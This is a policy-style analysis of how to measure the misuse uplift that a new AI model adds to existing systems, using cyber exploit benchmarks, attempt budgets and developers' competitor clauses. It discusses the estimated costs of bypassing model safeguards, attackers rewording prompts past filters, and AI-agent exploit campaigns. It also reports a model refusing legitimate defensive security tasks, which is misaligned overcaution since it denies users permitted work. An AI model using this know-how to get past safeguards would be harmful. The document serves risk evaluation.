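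Automation could make biological attempts more like software attempts. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies, dealt with some breakdowns and interpreted some of the results. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. If such laboratories come to need less human help, an actor with access to one could make and check many more attempts than the novices in these trials, and the trial results would then understate how much persistence helps.

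## What a new model adds to what existing systems can already do

Releasing a new model gives an actor little misuse uplift if other AI models can already do what it does. The closest measure of uplift in test results is the new model's marginal contribution, which is the union coverage of a pool of systems with the new model minus the union coverage of the same pool without it.

### Two leading models in one pool

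Together, the seven systems tested on ExploitGym solved 190 of its 898 tasks. Each system's total and the overlaps that Wang and colleagues report give the following breakdown of the solved tasks.

| Solved by | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview only | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 only | 26 |
| Only the five weaker systems | 4 |
| Mythos and GPT-5.5, with or without the weaker systems | 91 |
| Mythos and a weaker system, but not GPT-5.5 | 10 |
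| GPT-5.5 and a weaker system, but not Mythos | 3 |

Mythos solved 157 tasks on its own and added 56 to the 134 that the other six systems covered. GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks on its own but added only 26 to the 164 that the others covered.

Pooling therefore raises the estimate of what an actor could do from 157 tasks to 190 and lowers the number credited to Mythos from 157 to 56. A developer who cites the pool to argue that its model adds little should also report how much the whole pool can do.

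How much a new model adds also depends on how hard the targets are. With the targets' standard defences on, Mythos still solved 45 tasks, and the other systems had 24 successes between them. Even if all 24 were on different tasks, Mythos added at least 21 tasks and nearly doubled the pool's coverage. With the defences off, it increased coverage by 42%. An evaluator who tested only with the defences off would have understated Mythos's contribution.

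A count of tasks may not show what kind of attack a model adds. GPT-5.5 solved 22 tasks in the Linux kernel, compared with 12 for Mythos and two for all the other models combined, so at least eight of its kernel tasks were ones no other model had solved. Wang and colleagues regard kernel tasks as an especially strong sign of advanced ability, so the 26 tasks that GPT-5.5 added may deserve more weight than their number suggests.

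These figures come from one attempt per system, and more attempts could move them in either direction. Suppose a new model has a 50% chance of solving a task per attempt and the existing pool has a 5% chance each time all its systems try once. After k rounds, the chance that the new model has succeeded and the old pool has not is

0.95^k × (1 − 0.5^k).

Adding the new model raises the actor's chance of succeeding at least once by 48 percentage points after one round, 75 after five, 36 after twenty and 0.6 after a hundred. The gain grows at first because extra attempts raise the chance of success faster with the new model than without it. It later shrinks because an actor with a hundred attempts would almost certainly have succeeded using the existing systems alone. The same release can therefore add a lot for an actor who makes only a few attempts and almost nothing for one who makes a hundred.

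### The argument for marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues for comparing a model's risks with what people could already do without it. The paper is about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

One claim is that a release is responsible only for harm that would not have happened without it. This is hard to dispute for a single decision, but it becomes a problem when several developers reason this way at the same time.

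The second premise is that malicious actors already have other means of causing harm. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of open models that can accurately describe dangerous pathogens, information that is also on the internet. Whether this premise is true is an empirical question, and the answer changes as models improve. A web search is a fair substitute for a model that recites facts but a poor one for an agent that writes an exploit.

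Existing defences stop some of the new harm, and defenders can add more. An email filter can catch a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it. But AI-generated images of child abuse could overwhelm the police, even though they are already illegal. The relevant comparison is therefore between the harm that gets past defences with the model and the harm that gets past them without it.

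The last premise is that someone can estimate the added risk well enough to act on it. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps: identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, show evidence of added risk, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state the assumptions. They checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They add that an incomplete study may still be sound, but does not by itself show that open models increase the risk.

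The marginal-risk argument is about what to measure. It doesn't settle whether a developer must show that a model's added risk is small before releasing it, or may release it until someone demonstrates added risk. Missing evidence counts against release under the first rule and in favour of it under the second.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied their framework to two cases, and judged the added risk from open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. In the software case, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That judgment dates from early 2024 and needs checking against current models. The framework does not weigh a release's benefits or cover threats nobody has thought of, so its creators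 do not treat it as a complete rule for release decisions.

### The baseline rises with every release

Suppose the next model solves 200 ExploitGym tasks, including all 190 that the seven systems together solved. It adds 10 tasks to what those seven systems can do, but 139 to the 61 that the five weaker systems solved. Each release raises the baseline for the next one, so a dangerous model can look harmless because earlier models could already do most of the same tasks.

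The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, describes the alternative, a baseline fixed at one point in time. If evaluators compare each new model with what people could do in 2023, for example, they can still see gradual increases. But a developer who used only a fixed baseline might hold back a model for capabilities that anyone can already get by downloading an existing one. Evaluators can report both how much more people can do than at the baseline date and how much of that increase comes from the new release.

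### Credit depends on who goes first

Mythos and GPT-5.5 both solved 47 ExploitGym tasks that none of the weaker systems solved. Whichever of the two is added to the pool first gets credit for all 47.

| Order of release | Added by Mythos | Added by GPT-5.5 | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five weaker systems, Mythos, GPT-5.5 | 103 | 26 | 190 |
| Five weaker systems, GPT-5.5, Mythos | 56 | 73 | 190 |

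Both models appeared in April 2026, so a few weeks' difference in timing could have reversed the result. It would have been more serious if each developer had assumed that the other would release its model first. Mythos would then have counted for 56 tasks and GPT-5.5 for 26, a total of 82. Together they actually added 129, so neither developer would have taken responsibility for the remaining 47.

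Small additions can build up in the same way. Under a rule that allowed any release adding less than seven percentage points to the others' coverage, both models would have passed because they added 6.2 and 2.9 points, but together they raised coverage by 14.4 points. In the extreme case, two identical models would both pass, however dangerous they are, because each adds nothing if the other is available.

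### Does averaging over the orders help?

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each system's contribution over every order in which the systems could be added. For union coverage, the credit for a task goes to the first system added that can solve it. In a random order, each system that can solve the task is equally likely to be that one, so they share the credit equally.

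With the five weaker systems treated as one participant, Mythos gets

56 + 10/2 + 47/2 + 44/3 ≈ 99 tasks.

The 44 are tasks that all three participants solved. GPT-5.5 is credited with about 66 tasks and the weaker systems with about 25. The shares add up to 190, so the method counts every task. The order in which developers released their systems does not affect the shares.

But the shares change when someone releases a copy of a model. If another company released an exact duplicate of Mythos, the pool would still cover 190 tasks, but the original's share would fall from 99 to 58 and the duplicate would also receive 58. Splitting the weaker group into five participants would also change the shares.

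The Shapley value is therefore better suited to dividing responsibility afterwards, for instance when companies share the cost of a defence programme. It is a poor guide to whether to release a model now, because it averages over release orders that can no longer happen. A developer needs to know what the release would change, given the systems people already have and those other companies are about to release. If two developers are deciding at the same time, the simplest remedy is to assess both models as one addition, which here gives 129 tasks.

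### What developers' frameworks allow

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), found that at least six of the thirteen AI organisations with published safety frameworks refer in some form to the comparison with rivals.

| Company | Position in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent ones. It would then call for US regulation. |
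| OpenAI | Might adjust its safeguards if another developer's highly capable model lacks comparable ones, provided that overall risk does not rise meaningfully. It would announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. |
| Google DeepMind | Might adjust a model's security level if its abilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. |
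| Meta | Sets its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. |
| Microsoft | Considers uplift compared with other available tools, including open-weight models. |
| Amazon | Considers uplift beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models. |

Some of these texts have since changed. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is a second version of the policy in the table.

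The reasoning behind the clauses is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little when a similar model has none. Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitive but doubt that companies can apply it reliably. A company would have to show that the rival's model has crossed the threshold, that its safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Companies find it difficult to tell whether even their own models have crossed the threshold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. Judging a rival's safeguards is harder still, because developers keep some of them confidential.

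Even an accurate comparison of a new model with existing systems can miss an increase in risk. Harms such as bad medical advice grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe model adds to them even if it can do nothing new. Models can also be more harmful together than separately, as Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found with flawed code. In that experiment, someone who counted only the extra tasks the capable model solved alone would have put its contribution at zero.

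Williams and colleagues warn that one company's lapse could lead several others to relax their safeguards at once, or that small increases in risk could accumulate unnoticed. They point out that no aviation regulator would let an airline lower its standards because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport rules also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the best current practice. The company clauses allow comparison with a rival that has weaker protection, which pulls standards down.

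OpenAI's conditions reduce this danger but don't remove it. A promise to stay more protective than a rival requires little if the rival has almost no protections. The safeguard therefore depends mostly on the condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully, which is the hardest to verify.

### Who can use the pool

How much a new model adds depends on which systems an actor can already use. In ExploitGym, Mythos solved 56 tasks that none of the other systems solved. An actor with only the five weaker systems would have gained 103 tasks from Mythos, and an actor with only GLM-5.1, which solved four tasks, would have gained at least 153.

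ExploitGym tested the models with their deployment-time safety filters off, through programmes for approved security researchers. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on and used their standard prompt, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit. In 88% of cases, the filters stopped it before it used any tools. GPT-5.5 would therefore not have helped an ordinary customer using that prompt with any of the 26 tasks it added for an approved researcher. Because the test used only one prompt, it does not show how well the filters would stop someone who keeps rewording the request.

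Open-weight models are among the existing systems available to anyone who can pay for the computing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released about four months earlier on short cyber tasks. On longer simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Once the weights are public, the developer can't monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and users can often train away its refusals. Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that a full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

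A new model's marginal contribution lasts until downloadable models catch up. If a closed model could enable a hundred attacks that downloadable models can't, and those models would catch up in six months, releasing it without safeguards makes the attacks possible six months sooner. Defenders could have used that time to repair software, so even a temporary contribution can matter a great deal.

The measured gap between a new model and existing ones depends on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that in Z.ai's own tests its next model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which requires working exploits. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed models on Epoch AI's index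 of cyber ability. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners and later released its weights, which let nearly everyone add it to the systems they could already use.

### An open-weight model and the Firefox updates

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, describe what GLM-5.3 could do for an actor with no special access. Mozilla publishes the code of Firefox's security fixes before the updates reach users, and each fix gives a clue to the flaw it repairs. The Epoch AI team gave the model only the information available when each version came out and up to 48 hours to build an attack. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The fastest success took 12 hours, and no provider's safeguards interfered. An attacker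 could have read files from a person's computer just by getting them to visit a prepared web page.

The $1,000 price excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including experiments and a realistic offline copy of the target, and only about $6,000 of that went to the six final attacks. An actor starting from nothing might have to spend much of the same amount before the first attack, though each later one would be cheap. The attacks on the newest versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after Epoch AI reported it, so the next attack may be harder. Similar attempts on Chrome cost about another $100,000 and failed.

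Anthropic had reported in June that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes. The two results are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counted exploits that ran code, while the Epoch AI team needed to read a file and could use whichever fix worked. Still, GLM-5.3 probably added little for someone who already had Mythos. It added a lot for everyone else, because it made available a kind of attack that had previously required scarce expertise or restricted access.

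Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that such abilities translate into comparable harm. Early in October he argued that an accidental release of Mythos's weights would have been more or less fine, because GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and little seemed to have changed in the month after its weights came out. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), written at the end of October after a series of serious software flaws became known, largely stands by this view, though Lambert said he was nervous about it. He still expected faster change rather than a sudden jump in risk, and noted that a Firefox exploit is only one of several steps in an attack, because the attacker must also get people to visit the page.

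That last point is sound and applies to every exploit benchmark. The quiet month is weaker evidence, because stolen data may take months to surface and GLM-5.3 may not have matched Mythos. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* stated in August that no open-weight model had yet reached Mythos's level. GLM-5.3 was released that month. If it trailed closed models by six to seven months, it would match those of early 2026, before Mythos appeared.

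### The least protected capable model

Closed models differ greatly in how well their safeguards hold. In July 2026, the research non-profit FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which compared four of them. It estimated how much a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a reusable way to bypass each model's safeguards on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

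| Model | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all the domains tested, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, estimated at over $14,000 |

The last two figures are estimated lower bounds for one set of attacks, and a more skilled attacker might do better. For some models, expertise increased the number of successful methods tenfold. All four figures measure the cost of the search, not a market price.

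FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so security depends largely on the frontier model with the weakest safeguards that the attacker can access. Union coverage counts a task as available to the actor if any one model can and will do it, even if the others have strong safeguards.

A model that accepts a harmful request must also be able to fulfil it, and FAR.AI's comparison measures safeguards, not ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 12 ExploitGym tasks with its filters off, compared with 157 for Mythos, so breaking Gemini's safeguards would have given an actor access to the smaller set of attacks. The weakest safeguards matter most when the model they protect can do a task that the actor has no easier way to do.

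How often the actor wants to use the model matters too. If J is the cost of getting past the safeguards, c the cost of an attempt and p its chance of success, the expected cost of succeeding at n similar tasks is

J + n × c / p.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a strong model's safeguards cost $14,000 to break, and each attempt at a task then costs $35 and succeeds half the time. A weak model's safeguards cost $58 to break, and each attempt costs $9 and succeeds 1% of the time. For a single task, the weak model is cheaper, at about $960 on average against $14,070. From 17 tasks onwards, the strong model is cheaper, because the actor pays to break its safeguards only once. A poorly protected weak model therefore helps someone with one target more than a group with many. The calculation assumes that the actor can check every result and that the method of breaking the safeguards keeps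 working. If the developer notices the misuse and closes the account or fixes the vulnerability, the actor has to pay to break the safeguards again.

Once an open-weight model can do a task, J is close to zero for anyone able to run it, and the safeguards on closed models do little to prevent that attack. The marginal-risk argument is strongest for these tasks, but it doesn't justify relaxing safeguards on tasks that only the closed model can do. A company that weakens all its safeguards because an open model has caught up on some tasks also makes its model easier to misuse for the rest.

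The least protected model also matters less when something else stops the actor, such as alert defenders or a lack of laboratory skill.

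## Setting and reporting the number of attempts and the choice of systems

Published tests of hacking ability have given models from one to 30 attempts per task. In the tests that Wei and colleagues compared in 2025, Anthropic counted success within 30 attempts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI within 12 for o3 and o4-mini, and the UK and US government institutes within ten for OpenAI's o1. The academic benchmark NYU CTF used five attempts, and Cybench used three.

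A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt on every task would score 14% within three attempts, 40% within ten and 79% within 30. Someone comparing these scores could easily mistake a difference in the number of attempts for a difference in ability.

OpenAI calculated its pass@12 from 16 runs per task, only four more than the minimum. One success in 16 runs gives a task a pass@12 of 75%, so a single lucky or wrongly graded run can make the task look mostly solved.

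### Recent practice

Tests from the past year still vary. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026), included in the table, ran eight models on Cybench with a spending limit on each run.

| Test | Attempts per task | Limit on each attempt | Main result | Systems combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | 1 | Two hours | Tasks solved | Seven |
| Cybench, run by Kassianik and colleagues | 3 | $2.10 for most models | Average success rate | None |
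| CWE-bench | 4 | One hour | pass@1 and pass@4 | Eleven |
| SCONE-bench | 8 | One hour | Success within eight attempts | Ten |
| AISI's test of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | 10 | Token budget | Complete attacks in ten attempts | None |

A benchmark team that already tests many models side by side can report a combined total with almost no extra work, but a company that tests only its own new model has no other results to include.

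A report has to define "three attempts", because the phrase can mean several things. Kassianik and colleagues ran each challenge three times and averaged the results, which estimates pass@1. The same runs could also have given pass@3. Within each run, the agent could submit up to three answers, so a run with two wrong answers and one right one counted as a success.

### Setting k from a budget

Evaluators can choose k by working out how many attempts a particular actor could afford. If the actor has a budget B for one target and each attempt costs c, then

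k = B / c,

rounded down. At ExploitGym's price of $34.55 per attempt with GPT-5.5, $100 buys two attempts and $10,000 buys 289. The $36 that bought the actor in Wei and colleagues' study 33 attempts with a small open model would buy only one.

Limits on time and checking can lower k further. Suppose the actor with $10,000 has a week, each attempt takes two hours, and five can run at once. That leaves time for 420 attempts, more than the money allows. But if someone has to check each result by hand and can check only ten a day, only 70 attempts are useful. The evaluator should set k to the smallest of the three limits, here 70.

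Failed attempts often cost more than successful ones, because a system stops when it solves the task but may keep going until the limit when it is stuck. In the Cybench test, a run by DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about $0.42 on average. At that price, $10 buys 23 attempts, but if every failure uses the full $2.10 limit, it buys only four attempts. An actor who hasn't succeeded yet has paid only for failures, so c should be the cost of a failed attempt.

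Kassianik and colleagues also used their existing runs to estimate the success rate with smaller budgets. They replayed the spending record of each DeepSeek run and counted a success only if the model had reached it before spending $0.80. The success rate was 76.1% under that limit and 86.4% under the full $2.10. One set of runs can therefore give the success rate for every lower spending limit. Testing whether two runs at a lower limit would do better than one at the full limit requires repeated runs at the lower limit.

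Extra money helps more on some kinds of tasks than others. In a second test, models investigated records of past attacks as a company's security staff would. Raising DeepSeek's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 improved its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

### Reporting cost per success

Alongside k, a report should give the cost per success, which for a single task is c / p on average. An average over many tasks can mislead. Suppose attempts cost $50 each and a system has a 50% chance of success on half the tasks and a 0.5% chance on the other half. The average cost per success across all tasks is $198, but an actor who wants to succeed at any one of the easy tasks would pay about $100, and one who needs to succeed at a particular hard task would pay about $10,000.

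Reports also need to explain how they calculated the cost per solved challenge. Kassianik and colleagues give $1.16 for GPT-5.5 and $1.45 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. They seem to have divided the cost of all three runs by the average number of challenges solved in one run, since Claude Opus 4.8's total cost comes to $2.43 per challenge, which is more than the limit for a single run. If so, each successful run cost about a third of the published figure, or $0.39 for GPT-5.5 and $0.48 for DeepSeek.

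In a search for unknown flaws, the cost of the successful run leaves out what was spent on the other runs. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. The search took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000, or less than $20 per run on average. Nobody could have known beforehand which run would find the flaw, so the cost of the whole search is a better guide to what an actor would have to spend. The search also produced several dozen other findings, so the cost of any one finding is hard to determine.

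Prices go out of date quickly. According to Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, publicly available models could not find a serious flaw in Chrome's V8 engine in May, but finding it cost $43 in July and $4 in September. If those are the prices of a single run, $350 buys eight runs in July and more than 80 in September. Xint sells automated security testing, and this is only one flaw, so the rate of change may not be typical. Still, evaluators should date the prices they report and recalculate k when prices change.

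### What $1.2 million bought in the Linux kernel

In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported the cost of a large search. Agents using an unreleased model found 948 distinct flaws in the Linux kernel that let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it. They built a working exploit for each and proposed fixes. The run cost $1.2 million at OpenAI's prices for outside customers, or about $1,280 per flaw.

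Antipov (2026) describes the stages of the work in *$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux*. Agents first chose 5,034 areas of code, about 7% of the kernel, and found 2,308 possible flaws in them within 12 hours. Over the next 30 hours, they reproduced 1,724 of these on virtual machines. They then wrote 1,169 exploits that gave full control, but some were variants of the same flaw, so the final count was 948. Dividing the total cost by all 1,169 exploits would have given $1,038 each, almost a fifth below the cost per distinct flaw.

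The $1,280 is the average cost of finding one flaw of this type anywhere in a very large program. An actor who already has limited access to a Linux machine might be satisfied with any of the 948 flaws and could stop searching after finding one. Someone who needs a flaw in one particular component could pay far more and still find nothing. An actor with no access to the machine would first need to get access some other way.

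The average also doesn't show how quickly the search was running out of flaws. Finding the last hundred may have cost much more than finding the first hundred. Outsiders could judge this only if OpenAI published the number of flaws found at each level of spending. The agents also chose which areas to search, and probably chose promising ones, so multiplying up from 7% of the code to about 13,500 flaws in the whole kernel would probably give too high a figure.

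An attacker would also pay for different things. The $1.2 million covers writing fixes, which an attacker doesn't need, but leaves out the work of building the system and the time of the specialists who reviewed the results. An outsider also couldn't have bought access to the model in October.

An earlier run in July, using GPT-5.6 Sol, found 166 flaws for $513,690, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026). That is about $3,100 per flaw, so the cost per flaw fell by nearly 60% in three months, even though Linux developers had been fixing flaws. The newer model probably explains much of the drop, but OpenAI also spent more than twice as much in October, and changes to the rest of the system may have helped.

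OpenAI compared its costs with past prizes at hacking competitions. By that measure, the 948 exploits would have been worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million, or roughly $20,000 to $70,000 each. Nobody could sell all 948 at those prices, because selling that many would push the price down. But an actor who wants one or two has a good reason to keep paying for attempts, given the difference between a $1,280 cost and a $20,000 prize.

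### Many actors at once

A budget gives the value of k for one actor. The risk to society also depends on how many actors try. If N people each make k attempts at their own target, and each attempt has a chance p of success, the expected number of people who succeed is

N × (1 − (1 − p)^k).

Even a very low pass@1 can matter for a model with many users. Suppose 10,000 people make two attempts each, and the chance p that an attempt succeeds is 0.05%. Each person has only a 0.1% chance of success, but about ten would succeed. An evaluator who tested the same system 30 times would see no successes 98.5% of the time.

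The formula gives the right average even if the actors' results are related, but the actual number of successes can then be far from that average. For example, 10,000 actors might average ten successes. If each actor succeeds or fails independently, the number of successes is almost always between three and 20. But if there is only a 1% chance that the model can do the task at all, and each actor has a 10% chance of success if it can, then there is a 99% chance that nobody succeeds and a 1% chance that about a thousand do.

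People who use the same model share its blind spots, and people who attack the same software face the same flaws and fixes. By the end of OpenAI's ten-day Linux study, developers had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws and were publicly discussing 299. Radar Digital notes that these numbers partly reflect the Linux community's independent work. So different searchers find the same flaws, and when one of them prompts a fix, it removes the flaw for everyone else. Adding up what each actor could find alone would count many flaws more than once.

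A single success can also affect many victims. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes an attack in August and September in which one operator directed a few hundred AI agents at a widely used print-management program. The agents used a cheap open-weight model to write exploits for two flaws that had become public four days earlier. The first break-in came less than four hours after the operator started, and the campaign eventually compromised 395 organisations in 48 countries. Counting these as 395 successes would badly overstate how often actors succeed, while counting them as one would miss nearly all the damage. Evaluators need to estimate separately how many actors succeed and how many victims each success affects.

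N is usually the least certain number in this calculation. A company can look for suspicious accounts on its own service, but nobody can count the people running a downloaded model. Giving the expected number of successes for several values of N is safer than choosing one value.

### What a report should contain

The most useful thing an evaluator can publish is the number of attempts and successes for each task and system. Readers can use these counts, but not averages alone, to calculate pass@1, pass@k for any k up to the number of attempts, and union coverage for any group of systems. Refusals need their own column because a refusal shows that a safeguard worked on that attempt, not whether the model could have done the task. In the Cybench test, GPT-5.6 Terra failed in 40 of 117 runs, 39 of them refusals. Its 65.8% success rate is a reasonable estimate of what a customer would get with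 that prompt, but it probably understates what the model can do.

The report should also show the whole curve from one attempt up to the budget-based k. If it gives only a single value of k, readers may suspect that the evaluator chose it to make the model look safe or dangerous. The gain from the last doubling of attempts indicates whether the curve is levelling off. If the budget allows more attempts than the evaluator made, the report should mark the rest of the curve as a prediction. A result of no successes can look much more conclusive than it is, so for those tasks the report should give an upper limit on the chance of success.

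Graders make mistakes, and a few wrongly accepted attempts can raise pass@k and union coverage considerably. In an early run of OpenAI's Linux system, 20 of 200 successful attacks gained control through a flaw other than the one the agent was supposed to exploit. OpenAI then tightened the check. As in ExploitGym, an attacker might not care about the difference, so the report should state whether "success" means completing the assigned task or achieving the attacker's goal.

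The errors can be much larger where no machine can check the result. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological misuse, with a language model as the judge. On 100-point scales, the judge rated the models' resistance to misuse about 24 points higher than three human experts did, and the harmfulness of their answers about 18 points higher. The experts agreed closely with one another. The judge mostly ranked the answers in the same order as the experts, so *FUSE* uses the judge's scores to compare models and not to measure absolute risk. Any threshold for "success" on such a scale would need to account for these differences.

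The report should name every system in the pool, including its version and scaffold. The evaluator should fix this list before seeing any results, because choosing the pool afterwards favors combinations that succeeded by luck. The list should match the systems the actor could use, with safeguards on or off as they would be for that actor.

The report should compare the pool of systems with its best single system, first at equal numbers of attempts and then at equal cost, to separate the benefit of using different systems from the benefit of making more attempts.

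### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer about to release a new system wants to know how much the release would help someone who can spend $500 on each target, works on a private copy of the software, and can check an exploit by running it. Before the test, the developer fixes a pool of two systems, the new one ($50 per attempt) and the best one already available to this actor ($25 per attempt). The $500 buys ten attempts with the new system or 20 with the old one. In the test, each system makes 20 attempts at each of ten tasks, with no refusals.

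| Task | Successes by the new system | Successes by the old system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 |
| 2 | 18 | 12 |
| 3 | 14 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The unbiased estimator from Chen and colleagues gives pass@k for each system, and combining the two systems' results task by task gives union coverage.

| Measure | New system | Old system | Both |
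|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 33.5% | 20.5% | |
| pass@5 | 54% | 39% | |
| pass@10 | 62% | 47% | |
| pass@20 | 70% | 50% | |
| Union coverage, ten attempts each | | | 71% |
| Success with $500 per task | 62% | 50% | 63% |
| Average cost per success | $149 | $122 | |

The last figure in the $500 row is for an actor who splits the money equally between the two systems, buying five attempts with the new one and ten with the old one.

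The new system succeeds about a third of the time in one attempt, but this actor would eventually succeed on about 62% of tasks. Going from ten to 20 attempts adds eight points, almost as much as going from five to ten, so the curve shows no sign of levelling off and a richer actor would probably do better still. The new system's 20 failures on each of tasks 9 and 10 are compatible with a 78% chance of success in ten attempts.

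Adding ten attempts by the old system raises the score from 62% to 71%. Ten more attempts by the new system would have raised it to 70%, so nearly all of the gain comes from the extra attempts. At equal cost, using both systems also scores only about one point higher than using the new system alone. The old system still matters to an actor whose target resembles task 8, which the new system never solved.

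How much the release adds depends on whether the actor's budget is limited. With ten attempts per system, adding the new system to the old one raises coverage from 47% to 71%, an increase of 25 points when calculated before rounding. With a fixed $500, the increase is only 13 points, because money spent on the new system can't be spent on the old one. The developer should report the 13-point increase for this actor, and the 25-point increase for an actor limited by something other than money.

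The old system costs less per success on average, but it mostly succeeds on the easy tasks. On task 7, the new system's only success took $1,000 worth of attempts, twice what this actor can spend.

Before publishing, the developer should check that one success by hand. If it is a grading error, pass@1 would fall by only half a percentage point, but pass@10 would fall by five. With only ten tasks, the new system's pass@10 also has a standard error of about 14 points as an estimate for other tasks of this kind. That is larger than the increase the release is supposed to cause.

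### Objections

Thirty attempts by GPT-5.5 at every ExploitGym task would cost about $930,000, but an evaluator doesn't need that many to show that a model is dangerous. If the model already succeeds often enough in three attempts to require stronger safeguards, another 27 won't change the decision. A large number of attempts matters mainly when a developer wants to claim that its model can't do something. Even then, the developer can concentrate on the tasks that the model has rarely or never solved. Thirty attempts at 50 such tasks would cost about $52,000, which a large company can afford but a small developer or a university may not. Repeating an eight-week laboratory trial 30 times isn't practical for anyone. When evaluators can't run many attempts, the honest course is to report a few with a wide interval and avoid claiming that the model can't do the task.

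A more serious worry is false alarms. If success by any system in any of hundreds of attempts counts as danger, nearly every model will eventually look dangerous, and companies may respond with safeguards that interfere with legitimate work. There is already some sign of this. Claude Fable 5 refused in all 117 of its runs in Kassianik and colleagues' Cybench test, and in five of 93 runs in which it was supposed to investigate an attack for the defenders.

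Evaluators can partly guard against overstating misuse risk by giving the actor's existing tools the same budget and number of attempts, then comparing the results. Companies also need thresholds designed for the measure they use. A limit of 20% might be sensible for pass@1, but for pass@100 it would flag systems that hardly anyone could use successfully in practice. If the actor's verifier is poor or failures would alert defenders, evaluators should use the lower success rates that account for this. A report that gives only the highest success rate can still overstate the risk.

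Publishing the results for every task could also help attackers by showing them which systems to combine for which job. Someone with several systems can find this out by trying them, but published results would save them time and money. Evaluators can publish the totals and the names of the systems in the pool, and give the results by task only to governments and approved researchers. Jin and colleagues do something similar by releasing the scores for individual questions while restricting access to the dangerous prompts and answers. OpenAI likewise withheld the technical details of new methods that its agents used on Linux. Restricting the results means fewer outsiders can check the calculations, but that seems worth accepting when two cheap systems together can do something dangerous that neither can do alone, at least until the developers have had time to respond.

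No developer can fully test its rivals' models. Tests run with an ordinary customer's access often measure a model's safeguards more than what it can do. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 106 of its 117 Cybench runs and succeeded in the other 11. A competitor who saw only the 9.4% success rate would greatly underestimate what an actor could do after getting past the safeguards. Developers can still test downloadable models thoroughly and closed models as the public receives them. These tests establish a minimum for what existing systems can do. A company shouldn't use that minimum to claim that its own model adds a lot or a little to existing capabilities, because stronger results from a rival's model could change the answer in either direction.

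### Who could run pooled tests

Government institutes are in the best position to test a whole pool. AISI has tested OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and it worked with CAISI on the assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. An institute with such access to several companies' models could run them all on the same private tasks, with the same limits, and keep the detailed results confidential. But its access depends on the companies' cooperation, and it may not be free to publish its findings.

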